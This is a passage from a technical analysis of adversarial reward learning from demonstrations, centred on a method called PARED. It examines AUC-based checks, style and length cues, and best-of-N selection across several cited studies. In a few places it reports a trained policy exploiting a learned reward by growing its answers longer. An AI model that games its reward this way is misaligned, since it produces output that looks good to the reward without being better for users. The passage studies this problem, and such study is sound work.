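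$$\log\frac{\mu(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}=\beta r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)+\text{a constant for the prompt},$$

so an answer loses points for being one the policy often writes, whatever its quality. The assumption itself is also doubtful. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational, and there is no obvious reason to expect either of a language model following a system prompt.

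There is some experimental evidence that rewards can separate equally well but differ in other ways. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to avoid toxic text, then tried to recover the reward behind that training. For a model with 70 million parameters, they ran the recovery for 60 epochs (passes over the data) and kept the reward model from each. Eight of the 60 distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with an F1 score above 0.80. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of relevant items found; on a balanced test set, putting every item in the relevant class gives 0.67.) Of these eight, three mainly penalised toxic sentences, three mainly rewarded non-toxic ones, and two did neither especially strongly but were notable for overall precision.

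Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength, because a practitioner can choose the reward that suits the task or combine several. But it is weaker evidence than it may appear. The 60 models are successive stages of one training run, and the reported differences are in the size of the rewards for each class. Adding a constant to every score would turn a reward that penalises toxic text into one that gives positive scores to non-toxic text, without changing any comparison between two answers. The classes are also toxic and non-toxic text, not expert and policy completions. The experiment confirms that different rewards can have similar classification scores, but it doesn't show that those rewards would train different policies.

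### Why a low score is ambiguous

A held-out AUC near chance, such as 0.51, may mean that the policy already writes like the expert, which is one possible reason for PARED's 0.522 after SFT. But the AUC can also be near chance when the two are very different, if the features omit the difference or the classifier fails to find it. Wiliński and colleagues therefore warn that an AUC near chance does not prove that the distributions are equal.

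Reducing completions to features often removes differences between them. If the policy gets dates wrong and the model that rates helpfulness for PARED gives the same rating regardless, a correct answer and an incorrect one can have identical features, and no classifier using those features can distinguish them. The total variation distance between the feature distributions can be 0 even when the distance between the text distributions is 1.

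The classifier's limits are easier to state exactly. Let $u$ be the list of inputs to PARED's logistic regression, that is, the features together with their squares and products. When all the weights are zero, the discriminator answers 0.5 to everything, and the gradient of the objective with respect to the weights is

$$\tfrac12\left(\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[u]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u]\right).$$

If the averages of $u$ are the same for the expert and the policy, this gradient is zero. Because the objective is concave, zero weights then maximize it. The penalty on large weights doesn't change this, since it is also smallest at zero. Wiliński and colleagues conclude that their discriminator tests whether the means, squares and pairwise products of the features match on average. It cannot detect any difference that leaves all of those averages unchanged, even with unlimited data.

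Such a difference can be as large as possible. Suppose there is one feature, and the expert's value is always +1 or −1, with equal probability, while the policy's values follow a standard normal distribution. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so a logistic regression on $x$ and $x^2$ learns zero weights and has an AUC of 0.5. Yet the distributions have a TV of 1, because the policy's value is practically never +1 or −1. Adding $x^4$ as an input raises the AUC to 1 on the same texts, since the classifier can then form the score $-(x^2-1)^2$, which is zero for every expert completion and negative for every policy completion.

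In practice the weights would not be exactly zero, because a finite sample never matches exactly. In this example, a tiny positive weight on $x^2$ alone would give an AUC of 0.68 and a tiny negative one would give 0.32, so repeated fits could score well above or well below chance. Variation this large between splits is a reason to suspect the classifier before concluding that the policy matches the expert.

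Lopez-Paz and Oquab ran a milder version of the same comparison. They drew samples from a normal distribution and from Student's t-distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and rescaled both to have the same mean and variance. The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which compares average ranks and is equivalent to computing an AUC on the raw values, did worst of all the methods they tried. A neural network with a single layer of 20 units was among the best. Making the network more flexible did not help much in their experiments, and a more flexible classifier needs more of the data for fitting, which leaves less for the test.

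The check can also miss a real difference when the test set is small. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's approximate formula, a classifier whose true accuracy is 55% has about an 88% chance of detecting the difference with 800 test completions but only 26% with 100, at the usual 5% significance level.

Fitting a stronger classifier to the same features, and then another to the full text, can show which explanation applies. If the first succeeds, the original classifier was too weak. If only the full-text classifier succeeds, the features omit the difference, though it may be a difference nobody wants to reward. If both fail on a large test set, the policy probably resembles the expert closely, and there is little left to learn by comparing it with these demonstrations.

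A reward with a low score can still be useful. For example, a program that gives higher rewards to answers with fewer arithmetic errors will have an AUC of 0.5 if the expert and the policy make equally many errors. It could still be very useful in best-of-N, because the policy's sixteen answers to the same problem may range from no errors to ten.

### Order and size of the scores

AUC and best-of-N depend only on the order of the scores, so applying any increasing function to a reward changes neither. The check therefore can't distinguish some rewards that have very different effects in reinforcement learning.

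A discriminator that gives two completions scores of $D=0.01$ and $D=0.02$ confidently attributes both to the policy. Under PARED's reward, $\log D$, the second is better by 0.69. Under GAIL's original $-\log(1-D)$, it is better by only 0.01. PARED's training objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, with a weight of 0.01 in the current version. If training reached the exact optimum of that objective, a reward advantage of $\Delta$ would multiply the odds of one completion over another by $\exp(\Delta/0.01)$. That factor is about 2.8 for GAIL's reward and $2^{100}$ for PARED's. Real training stops far short of this optimum, but the calculation shows how much the choice of function can matter even when both functions rank completions the same way.

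The choice between $\log D$ and $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward can even reverse which behaviour is better on average. Suppose a policy can write in a cautious style that always gets $D=0.5$, or in a risky style that gets 0.9 half of the time and 0.2 the other half. The cautious style has the higher average under $\log D$ (−0.69 versus −0.86), but the risky style has the higher average under $-\log(1-D)$ (1.26 versus 0.69).

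Skalse and colleagues show more generally that error-free comparisons between individual outcomes reveal only the order in which a reward ranks them, which is not enough to determine preferences between gambles, where outcomes are uncertain. Comparisons with Boltzmann noise, in which mistakes are more likely between outcomes of similar value, also reveal the sizes of the differences, given unlimited data. The only changes to the total reward that preserve every preference between gambles are multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant, a result that goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Sampling an answer from a language model is always a gamble in this sense.

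Some training methods remove much of the effect. GRPO, which PARED uses, samples a group of completions for each prompt. In its usual form, it subtracts the group's average reward from each completion's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, the better completion always gets +1 and the worse one −1, whichever increasing function produced the rewards. PARED samples four completions per prompt in the current version, and in groups of that size some of the difference remains:

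| D | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised log D | −1.16 | −0.81 | 0.84 | 1.14 |
| Normalised −log(1−D) | −0.80 | −0.79 | −0.07 | 1.65 |

The two rows are now on the same scale, but $\log D$ encourages both of the better completions, while $-\log(1-D)$ encourages only the best one. Normalisation also enlarges small differences. Four completions whose scores differ only in the third decimal place get adjusted rewards about as large as those in the table, so an ordering that may be noise changes the policy about as much as a clear one.

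## Is the reward recognising quality or recognising who wrote the text?

The expert and the policy are nearly always different writers, so part of what separates their completions may be source cues, which are features that reveal who wrote a text but have no bearing on its quality. For example, one model may write 400 words where another writes 150, or put a bold heading above every paragraph.

Testing on new prompts does not remove cues about who wrote the text, because a writer's habits change little from one prompt to the next. If an expert model ends its answer about autumn leaves by offering to explain more, it will probably end its answer about the tides the same way.

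### How a cue can crowd out quality

An invented example shows how much damage one cue can do. Suppose helpfulness scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10, and average 0.80 for the expert and 0.70 for the policy. The expert uses headings in 90% of its answers and the policy in 10%, and headings make no difference to quality. If headings and helpfulness are independent for each writer, the ideal discriminator's log odds for an answer with helpfulness $h$ are

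$$10\,(h-0.75)\pm\ln 9,$$

with a plus sign if the answer has headings and a minus sign if it does not. Headings therefore add 2 ln 9, or about 4.4, which is as much as raising helpfulness by 0.44. An answer with headings and a helpfulness of 0.50 outscores one without headings and a helpfulness of 0.90.

| Reward | Held-out AUC | Average helpfulness of the best-of-16 answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.76 | 0.88 |
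| Helpfulness and headings | 0.95 | 0.77 |

Typically, one or two of the sixteen policy answers have headings, and the second reward almost always scores one of those highest, however good the others are. Selecting answers this way still beats picking at random, which gives an average of 0.70, but it loses most of the benefit of sampling sixteen answers. The second reward is therefore the wrong choice, even though it has the higher AUC.

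### How easily a text gives away its source

Language models are easy to tell apart by their writing. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned classifier was 97.1% accurate at identifying which of five models (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek) had written a held-out text, compared with about 20% for guessing. Much of the signal was in word choice. The signal persisted when another language model rewrote, translated or summarised the texts, so passing the expert and policy completions through the same paraphraser would not reliably hide their origin.

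Differences between the two models' instructions can also help a discriminator tell which model wrote a text. For PARED's best-of-N candidates, Wiliński and colleagues told GPT-OSS-20B not to begin with an apology and not to write as if it had personal experiences. Some prompts also fixed the form of a refusal, for example by requiring exactly two sentences. The instructions for the expert, GPT-5.1, contain no such rules. If GPT-5.1 sometimes opens a refusal with "I'm sorry", a discriminator that takes the full text as input could identify the expert from the first two words.

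PARED's discriminator has no input that directly records an apology, but its features can still reveal who wrote the text. Length is one possible cue, and the topic features are a less obvious one. The expert and the policy answer the same prompts, so any difference in their topic proportions has to come from how they answer, including the words they use. One "topic" could consist of the vocabulary of refusals, or of words that one model uses unusually often.

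### The same writer on both sides

One way to look for source cues is to have a single model write both sets of completions. In the current version of PARED, Wiliński and colleagues compared answers GPT-5.1 wrote under the expert instructions with answers it wrote under neutral ones. The pooled AUC was 0.676, compared with 0.875 in the main setting, where GPT-OSS-20B was the policy. An AUC of 0.676 is far above chance for a test set of this kind, so something other than the model's identity separates the expert's answers.

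Replacing GPT-OSS-20B with GPT-5.1 changes both the quality and the style of the comparison answers, so the fall in AUC from 0.875 to 0.676 cannot be attributed to source cues alone. GPT-5.1 is probably the more capable model, so its neutral answers may be more accurate and complete, which would bring them closer to the expert's even if both models wrote in the same style. The whole fall could be due to quality, or most of it to style, and the two AUCs are not enough to tell which.

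There is also no natural way to express the fall in AUC as a percentage. Its distance above 0.5 shrinks by 53%, but the gap between the mean scores shrinks by 60% if we assume the scores are normal with equal variances.

The 0.676 is not a pure measure of quality either, because the expert instructions ask for a certain manner as well as good answers. The child version tells GPT-5.1 to be friendly, to avoid jargon and to suggest a trusted adult when it refuses. A discriminator can detect these traits even if the quality of the advice is the same.

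The control is also limited because, as Wiliński and colleagues describe it in the first version of the paper, it involves fitting a discriminator. A newly fitted discriminator can show that the features detect the effect of the expert instructions, but not that the reward fitted against GPT-OSS-20B relies on that effect. When the answers come from two different models, fitting may put most of the weight on differences between the models. Applying the original reward, unchanged, to the two sets of GPT-5.1 answers would be more informative. To isolate source cues, one would also want to test the reward on pairs of GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B answers that readers had rated equally good. If it still favoured GPT-5.1 in most of those pairs, quality could not be the reason.

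### Length as a cue

To examine length more directly, Wiliński and colleagues fitted a discriminator on only completion length and the five topic proportions, leaving out helpfulness and harmlessness. On held-out completions, its scores correlated with length at 0.94 for adults and 0.92 for children, so a straight-line fit on length alone accounts for about 88% and 85% of the variation in the scores. The largest weights were on length, its square, and its products with particular topics, except for one in the child discriminator that was on the square of a topic.

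These correlations show that a reward with no information about quality can still be fitted to demonstrations, and that such a reward mostly favours longer text. They are high partly because the discriminator had little other information to use. They don't measure how well length separates the expert from the policy, since a score can follow length closely even if the two sets of lengths overlap a lot.

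The reward still favours longer answers after the two quality scores are added. Wiliński and colleagues give some of the weights of a frozen discriminator that uses all eight features. Leaving aside the products of length and topic, these weights imply that adding 200 tokens to a 512-token safe refusal for a child (helpfulness 0.2, harmlessness 0.9) roughly doubles the odds that the discriminator assigns to the expert. For an answer that is both safe and helpful (0.9 on each), the same addition raises the odds by about half.

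This could be a source cue, but it could also reflect the expert's instructions. The child instructions tell GPT-5.1 to explain thoroughly and to say why it is refusing, which takes more words than a bare refusal. The weights don't show which of these is the cause, but they do identify a property that a policy could easily exploit. Completions did become much longer in one of PARED's training runs with a frozen reward.

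### An earlier case in robotics

Adversarial imitation had the same problem before anyone applied it to language models. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), Zolna, Reed and colleagues trained robots to imitate human operators from camera images. They found that discriminators tended to associate the expert with visual features irrelevant to the task. A discriminator that recognises the expert's recordings by something in the background gives the robot no useful information about how to move its arm.

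To fix this, they constrained the discriminator with a set of images in which the expert and the robot should not differ in any way that matters, such as frames from the start of an episode, before either has done much. The discriminator had to separate the expert from the robot overall while doing no better than chance on that set, which discouraged it from using anything already visible in those images.

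A similar constraint for text would need completions on which the expert and the policy are equally good, and very easy questions might supply some. If both models correctly answer "What is the capital of France?", a reward that still separates them depends on something other than correctness. But one-line answers may show different habits from long ones, so a discriminator could pass this test and still rely on the layout of longer answers.

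### Replacing the demonstrations with SFT outputs

Sun and van der Schaar change the positive examples instead. They argue that when the demonstrations come from a human or a stronger model, details such as the choice of verbs or the response format can dominate the fitted reward. They therefore train the policy on the demonstrations with SFT, then use completions from the resulting model as positives and completions from the model before SFT as negatives. Both sets come from versions of the same model, so the discriminator cannot rely on differences between model families.

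They compare this reward with two alternatives that also use the demonstrations as positives. One uses the initial model's completions as negatives, and the other uses the SFT model's. They expect the one with SFT negatives to be the worst of the three, because SFT brings the model closer to the demonstrator in the properties one wants to teach, so a larger share of the remaining difference is due to who wrote the text. PARED's AUC of 0.522 after SFT fits the claim that the model moved closer to the demonstrator, since there was almost no difference left to detect in its eight features, but a discriminator with access to the full text might still have found many differences.

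Sun and van der Schaar tested the rewards on two tasks built from HH-RLHF prompts, with GPT-4 as the demonstrator. They used GPT-2, a small and old model, with 25,600 demonstrations for harmlessness, and a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with 42,700 demonstrations for helpfulness. They used each reward to select among samples from the SFT model, then rated the selected answers with publicly available reward models. The reward fitted on SFT outputs against initial outputs had the highest win rates and scores of the three, and matched or exceeded a reward trained on human preference pairs.

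GPT-4 then judged answers selected by this reward against answers selected by the preference-based reward, and against the SFT model's answers without selection:

| Task | Compared with | Win | Tie | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Selection by preference-based reward | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Harmlessness | No selection | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Helpfulness | Selection by preference-based reward | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |
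| Helpfulness | No selection | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |

In GPT-4's judgements, the reward clearly improves on the SFT model. Without any preference labels, it beats the preference-based reward on harmlessness and loses to it by a smaller margin on helpfulness. But GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations, so it may favour answers that resemble its own. The judgements don't include the two rewards fitted on demonstrations, so the case for replacing the positives rests on ratings by other reward models, which may also be biased towards certain styles.

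The method has two drawbacks. First, it removes only the cues that SFT fails to transfer. SFT also copies the demonstrator's habits, and an opening phrase is easier to copy than sound judgement. If the SFT model picks up GPT-4's stock phrases, they will still separate the positives from the negatives. Second, the positives lose any good property that SFT fails to transfer. This matters more for helpfulness, where Sun and van der Schaar found that the SFT model did not reach the demonstrator's level, than for harmlessness, where it did slightly better than the demonstrator.

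### Putting both writers on both sides

A source cue is useful to a discriminator only if it predicts the label. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, weaken this connection by mixing the writers. Their method, R-AIRL, applies to questions with a definite answer, such as school maths problems. Each completion consists of a chain of reasoning and a final answer, and the two classes are made up as follows:

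- **Positives:** the expert's completions, together with policy completions that reach the same final answer as the expert.
- **Negatives:** policy completions that reach a different answer, together with expert completions into which the researchers have introduced errors.

For GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with solutions written by people, a program introduces errors by flipping a plus or minus sign, changing a number slightly, or swapping the final answer with an earlier result. The edited solution keeps almost all of the expert's style, so the discriminator has to detect the error to classify it correctly.

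Fanconi and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on different versions of the GSM8K data. The version without answer agreement appears to be the plain split, which labels all expert completions positive and all policy completions negative. The AUC in the table apparently measures how well correct completions are distinguished from incorrect ones, not the held-out separation of expert and policy completions.

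| Data used to fit the reward | Accuracy of the trained policy | Gain from reranking, in points | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer agreement | 31% | +4 | 0.62 |
| Answer agreement | 56% | +8 | 0.77 |
| With altered numbers | 58% | +10 | 0.78 |
| With swapped numbers | 56% | +15 | 0.84 |
| With flipped signs | 56% | +18 | 0.85 |

Answer agreement made the largest difference to the trained policy. Adding the edited solutions hardly changed the policy's accuracy, but it made the reward much better at choosing among samples. The reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 without answer agreement to 0.47 with it, and to 0.54 with the full set of edits. Its correlation with format fell from 0.28 to 0.11 with the edits.

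This is the most direct evidence here that separating expert from policy completions can produce a poor reward because of differences in style. It comes from one small model on one dataset, and each run trained its own policy, so the rewards may not have been scored on the same completions. The reward from the plain split was still somewhat useful, since its AUC of 0.62 is above chance and reranking with it helped a little.

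The gain also isn't due only to mixing the writers, because answer agreement adds information that the plain split lacks. Fanconi and colleagues point out that their method needs no external verifier, but when the expert's answer is correct, checking a completion against it amounts to checking whether the completion is right. They acknowledge that this check is imperfect, because a completion can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. The check is also unavailable for most requests to a chat assistant, such as explaining why leaves change colour, because the responses have no final answers to compare.

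Edits can introduce their own cues. For medical and general science questions, a program cannot create an error by flipping a sign, so Fanconi and colleagues had ChatGPT write plausible reasoning for each wrong option. If the original solutions come from another writer, ChatGPT's style becomes a sign of a bad answer.

A reward of this kind can be better and yet have lower held-out separation. Suppose it gives every correct completion one score and every incorrect completion a lower one. The expert is always correct, and the policy is correct a share $p$ of the time. An expert completion then outscores an incorrect policy completion and ties with a correct one, so

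$$\mathrm{AUC}=(1-p)+\frac{p}{2}=1-\frac{p}{2}.$$

With $p$ = 0.6, a reward that scores correctness perfectly has an AUC of 0.70, while one that only recognises the expert's style can reach 1.

### Learning only from the policy's own successes

Differences between writers disappear if the policy also writes the positive examples. In *AIRL-S*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sample solutions to each problem from the policy and keep those with correct final answers as references. They then train a discriminator to tell the references from the policy's current completions. The discriminator scores each step of a solution, so it is a process reward model. The main training set has 160,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, with eight sampled solutions for each.

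A small cue to who wrote the text could remain, because the stored solutions may come from earlier in training, when the policy wrote slightly differently. Jin and colleagues periodically remove low-quality entries and add newly found correct solutions, which should limit this cue.

In best-of-N selection with 64 samples, the resulting reward, which used no labels for individual steps, outperformed two existing process reward models by an average of 2.4 and 1.4 percentage points across three mathematics benchmarks and four models that generated the solutions. Jin and colleagues also compare complete systems, pairing each reward with the policy trained on it. Their system leads by more in this comparison, but its 6.0-point gain from selection is within the other three systems' range of 5.4 to 6.9. The larger lead therefore comes mostly from a better policy before selection. None of these comparisons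 isolates the effect of removing source cues, because no version of the reward was fitted on another model's solutions.

The drawback is that this method no longer uses demonstrations in the usual sense. Someone must be able to check final answers, and the reward can be learned only from solutions the policy already finds some of the time. A hospital that wants a model to write recommendations as its best doctors do could not use this method, because the policy may never produce such a recommendation and no program could check whether it had.

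### Restricting what the discriminator can use

PARED leaves the expert and policy completions as they are and limits the discriminator's inputs to a few features, so a favourite phrase doesn't affect the reward unless it changes one of those features. The method needs no answer checker and works for open-ended requests, but the reward misses any good property that the features omit.

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that the choice of input matters. Its method, VARL, combines a discriminator with a verifier, an automatic check of whether an output does its task. As Wiliński and colleagues summarise the results, discriminators given the raw text of stories exploited length and made training unstable, while those given summarised features led to steadier training. The verifier also limits the damage from source cues, because an output that fails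 the check earns no discriminator reward for sounding like the demonstrations. Among outputs that pass, the discriminator can still reward features unrelated to quality.

Choosing features takes judgement, and that judgement changed between the two versions of PARED. In the first version, Wiliński and colleagues left length out of the reward because a policy could exploit it. In the current version, they include it by default and refit the discriminator during training to prevent the exploitation. The drawback of leaving length out is that the reward cannot directly discourage an answer that is far too long.

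### When style is part of what the demonstrations teach

Much of this treats style as contamination, when style may be part of what the reward is meant to capture. A company that collects transcripts of its best support staff probably wants the model to learn their patience and tone as well as their product knowledge. In PARED, the child instructions ask for a friendly tone, simple words and the suggestion to talk to a trusted adult. A discriminator that detects these is detecting behaviour the researchers asked for, even though "trusted adult" is a stock phrase. In VARL, one aim is to preserve the structure and variety of human writing, so recognising that a person wrote a text is close to the discriminator's intended job.

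A cue is spurious only relative to an aim, as the objection says. A preference for short paragraphs could be a fault in a reward meant to improve medical accuracy and a success in one meant to teach a house style. So no statistical test on the completions alone can separate good cues from bad ones. Whoever commissions the reward has to say which properties they would still want if everything else about an answer stayed the same. Under PARED's instructions, "suggests a trusted adult when refusing a child" is one such property. The instructions give no reason to want the expert to differ on "does not begin with an apology", which applied only to the policy.

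Stating the aim does not specify how much of a wanted property to reward. Demonstrations may show that several hundred words are better than fifty, but not that two thousand would be even better. In PARED's frozen adult discriminator, length and its square both have positive weights, so the reward from these two terms keeps rising with length, even past the longest expert text.

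## Does separation predict better choices among the policy's own completions?

A high separation score does not guarantee better best-of-N choices, because the check measures a difference between the expert's text and the policy's. Best-of-N chooses among the policy's own answers to one prompt, so it needs a reward that ranks those answers by quality (within-policy ranking).

The answers about autumn leaves show that separation can be independent of how well a reward chooses among the policy's own answers. The demonstration outscored all three of the policy's answers, and best-of-3 picked B, the most helpful of them. If A and B swapped scores, best-of-3 would pick A, but neither the AUC nor the within-prompt pair accuracy would change. Shuffling a reward's scores at random among the policy's answers to each prompt would also leave both measures unchanged, while making best-of-N no better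 than picking at random.

Separation may help because real rewards don't assign scores at random. If the expert's answers are better because they are more helpful, and the policy's answers also vary in helpfulness, then a reward with a large weight on helpfulness will be useful both for telling the expert from the policy and for choosing among the policy's answers. Separation won't help if the property that distinguishes the expert's answers from the policy's hardly varies among the policy's answers, or varies without affecting their quality.

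### A model with normal scores

Suppose the policy's scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the expert's are normal with the same standard deviation and a mean that is higher by $d$. The difference between a random expert score and a random policy score is then normal with mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2$, so

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. PARED's pooled AUC of 0.875 in the current version requires $d=\sqrt2\times1.150$, or about 1.63 standard deviations.

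For best-of-16, let $\rho$ be the correlation between reward and quality among the policy's completions to one prompt. If the two are jointly normal, a completion whose reward is $z$ standard deviations above the mean has an expected quality $\rho z$ standard deviations above the mean. The highest of sixteen draws from a standard normal averages 1.77, so the expected gain in quality is $1.77\rho$ standard deviations. The gap $d$ does not appear in this result, and $\rho$ does not appear in the formula for the AUC. All of the following rewards could therefore have an AUC of 0.875:

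| ρ | Expected gain in quality, in standard deviations | Chance that the selected answer is better than a random other candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 76% |
| 1 | 1.77 | 100% |

A negative $\rho$ is possible too, and selection would then make the answers worse on average.

We cannot detect this from the selected answer's score. If the policy's scores vary as much within a prompt as across prompts, the selected answer scores 1.77 above the policy's mean, slightly more than the average demonstration's 1.63. Even with $\rho=0$, then, the discriminator would rate the selected answer as highly as a typical expert answer, although its expected quality is only average for the policy.

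### PARED's best-of-16 test

Wiliński and colleagues tested selection directly by comparing the highest-scoring of sixteen candidates for each prompt with a different one chosen at random from the same sixteen. They drew the candidates from GPT-OSS-20B, two under each of eight variants of its instructions. These included instructions to answer directly by default, to be cautious whenever a request is risky or ambiguous, and to respond like a calm coach. A language model judged each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. Pairs with conflicting verdicts counted as ties and were excluded from the win rate.

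| Audience | AUC, current version | Win rate, current version | Win rate, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.833 | 54.1% [48.8, 59.3] | 61.1% [55.6, 66.3] |
| Child | 0.910 | 62.7% [57.2, 67.8] | 65.8% [60.4, 70.9] |
| Pooled | 0.875 | 58.2% | 63.4% [59.6, 67.1] |

The brackets give 95% intervals. In the current version, the interval for adults includes 50%, so selection showed no clear improvement over choosing at random, despite an AUC of 0.833. Selection did help for children.

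If the normal model held and the judge measured quality without error, the current win rates would correspond to a $\rho$ of about 0.08 for adults, 0.24 for children and 0.15 for the two together. A $\rho$ of 0.15 would give an average gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with 1.77 standard deviations for a perfect reward.

The audience with the higher AUC also has the higher win rate, as expected if separation predicts selection. But two audiences can't establish a trend, and both results may have a common cause. The judge's instructions for children favour "safer, more conservative, age-appropriate behavior". GPT-5.1's instructions for children are similar, and harmlessness is one of the discriminator's inputs. Cautious answers would therefore be easier to identify as the expert's, and the judge would be more likely to prefer them.

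Even the modest gains are hard to interpret, for two reasons. In the first version, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the model that rated helpfulness and harmlessness, Gemma 3, were both Google models. Wiliński and colleagues count them as different model families, but they may share preferences, which would raise the win rate. Also, Gemma's ratings are already estimates of quality, so beating a random candidate doesn't show that the demonstrations contributed anything. Selecting the candidate with the highest helpfulness rating, without fitting a discriminator, would be a more demanding baseline.

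### Were the candidates too similar?

Wiliński and colleagues attribute the modest gain in the current version to low diversity among the candidates. This is plausible because all sixteen come from one model with the same core rules, and each must fit one of two short layouts.

But similarity alone would not lower the win rate in the normal model. Halving every difference in quality halves the average gain without changing which answer in each pair is better. Low diversity can still lower the win rate in two ways. The judge may be unable to tell similar answers apart and have to guess. The features may also fail to capture the small differences that remain, which lowers $\rho$. For example, if all sixteen candidates refuse, Gemma's scoring instructions allow little variation in ratings, and the choice depends mostly on topic proportions and length.

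The published counts from the first version give a rough limit on the effect of guessing. Of the judge's 800 comparisons, 174 were ties. If the judge guesses independently in each presentation order, half of the guessed pairs become ties and the other half look like real decisions. The 174 ties would then imply about 174 guesses among the 626 decided pairs. Removing these, half as wins and half as losses, would raise the win rate from 63.4% to about 69%. The true correction is probably smaller, because a judge that favours whichever answer comes first produces ties without adding false decisions. So guessing explains only part of the gap between the win rate and 100%, at least in that version.

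A direct test of the explanation would measure how much better the best of these candidates is than a random one. One judge could pick the best of the sixteen, and a second judge could compare that pick with a random candidate. If the pick won only about 60% of the time, the candidates would differ too little for selection to help much, whereas a 90% win rate would mean that they are diverse enough and the reward is the problem. Researchers could also generate more varied candidates, such as by sampling from several models, and check whether the win rate rises with the same reward. An easier test would use existing data to compare win rates between prompts where the sixteen rewards are spread out and prompts where they are nearly equal.

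### Higher separation with a lower win rate

The current version of PARED separates expert and policy completions better than the first version did, but it chooses less well among the policy's own completions. The pooled AUC rose from 0.849 to 0.875, while the win rate fell from 63.4% to 58.2%. The current version includes a length feature that the first version lacked.

Length could explain this. Only the GPT-OSS-20B candidates had to fit short layouts, so length helps separate them from GPT-5.1's completions. But the candidates differ much less in length among themselves, and a slightly longer one isn't necessarily better. Adding the feature could therefore raise the AUC while making selection among the candidates noisier.

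The comparison is uncontrolled, however, because length was not the only change. In the first version, the researchers fitted the best-of-16 reward on 4,000 demonstrations and took all evaluation prompts from the separate test portion of HH-RLHF. In the current version, the separation test uses 3,200 demonstrations for fitting and holds out a fifth of the same collection of completions. The topic features depend on the texts used to fit them, so the five topics may also differ. The discriminator has 44 inputs instead of 35, because adding length also adds its square and seven products with other features. The instructions for the candidates and the judge are the same in both versions, but the candidates themselves may differ.

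Results that don't involve a learned reward also changed. The model trained only with SFT on 4,000 demonstrations won 81.1% of decided comparisons against the original model in the first version and 79.0% in the current one. Adding length to the reward can't have caused that change, so differences of a couple of points may come from new training runs, samples or verdicts.

The best-of-16 win rate fell by more, 5.2 points, but this could still be chance. The widths of the current intervals imply about 340 decided comparisons for adults and 315 for children. If the two versions' tests were independent samples with the same true win rate, a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. The pair of results is therefore suggestive at most, though it does show that a reported AUC can rise without the reported win rate rising.

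A controlled comparison would take little work. One would fit the reward with and without length on the same demonstrations, score the same sixteen candidates with both, and send the judge only the prompts where the two rewards choose different answers.

### Selection when answers are right or wrong

Fanconi and colleagues offer more evidence on selection. Their questions have definite answers, so no judge has to assess the result. Their method, R-AIRL, labels policy completions by whether they agree with the expert's final answer, so its rewards are not fitted to the plain split between expert and policy completions. The discriminator scores individual tokens. They trained it on the last token only ("sparse"), on every fifteenth token ("interval") or on all tokens ("dense"). They tested each variant with three language models and three datasets, for 27 settings in total.

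Choosing the answer with the highest average reward from sixteen samples per question was more accurate than choosing at random in 26 of the 27 settings. The median gain was 2.5 percentage points. Many of the smaller gains are within the margins of error, but their consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for the dense reward with Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K maths problems. That policy had the most room to improve of the nine tested on GSM8K. Its accuracy was only 38.4% before selection, compared with 85.8% for the same model trained on the sparse reward, and selection raised it to only 55.7%.

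In an appendix, Fanconi and colleagues also report AUCs of 0.60 to 0.87 for how well each reward separates correct from incorrect answers. These AUCs are more relevant to selection than an expert–policy AUC, because the labels record whether an answer is right, not who wrote it. Yet across the 27 settings, the correlation between this AUC and the gain from selection is only about 0.3, or about 0.6 without the 17.4-point setting.

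The relation is probably not closer for two reasons. First, some policies have less room to improve. Qwen3-4B with the sparse reward on GSM8K has an AUC of 0.84 but gains only 2.5 points, starting from 90.4% accuracy. Second, an AUC of this kind normally pools answers to different questions, so a reward can have a fairly high AUC just by separating easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help to choose among sixteen answers to the same question. This may be why the sparse reward for Llama3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, has an AUC of 0.69 but lowered accuracy by a point when used for selection, although a loss that small could also be chance.

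The relation looks tighter when the model and dataset stay the same. Fanconi and colleagues trained a small Llama model on GSM8K eight times with different settings, such as the number of samples per prompt. The AUC for correctness ranged from 0.83 to 0.89 and the gain from 11 to 18 points, and the two had a correlation of about 0.7. The two also rose together in their experiment on answer agreement and deliberately introduced errors. These sets of runs are small, but they fit the idea that separating good from bad policy answers is the property that matters.

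The rewards could also rank answers from a policy they had not been fitted against. Fanconi and colleagues used rewards trained with Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B to choose among samples from an SFT version of Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy rose by 1.9 to 13.0 points in all 18 combinations of reward and dataset.

### More candidates do not always help

In the normal model, the gain is $\rho$ times the expected maximum of N draws, so it should keep growing with N. Fanconi and colleagues' tests with samples from SFT models include one reward that follows this pattern and one that does not. Both are sparse rewards, and the gains are in percentage points:

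| Number of candidates | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
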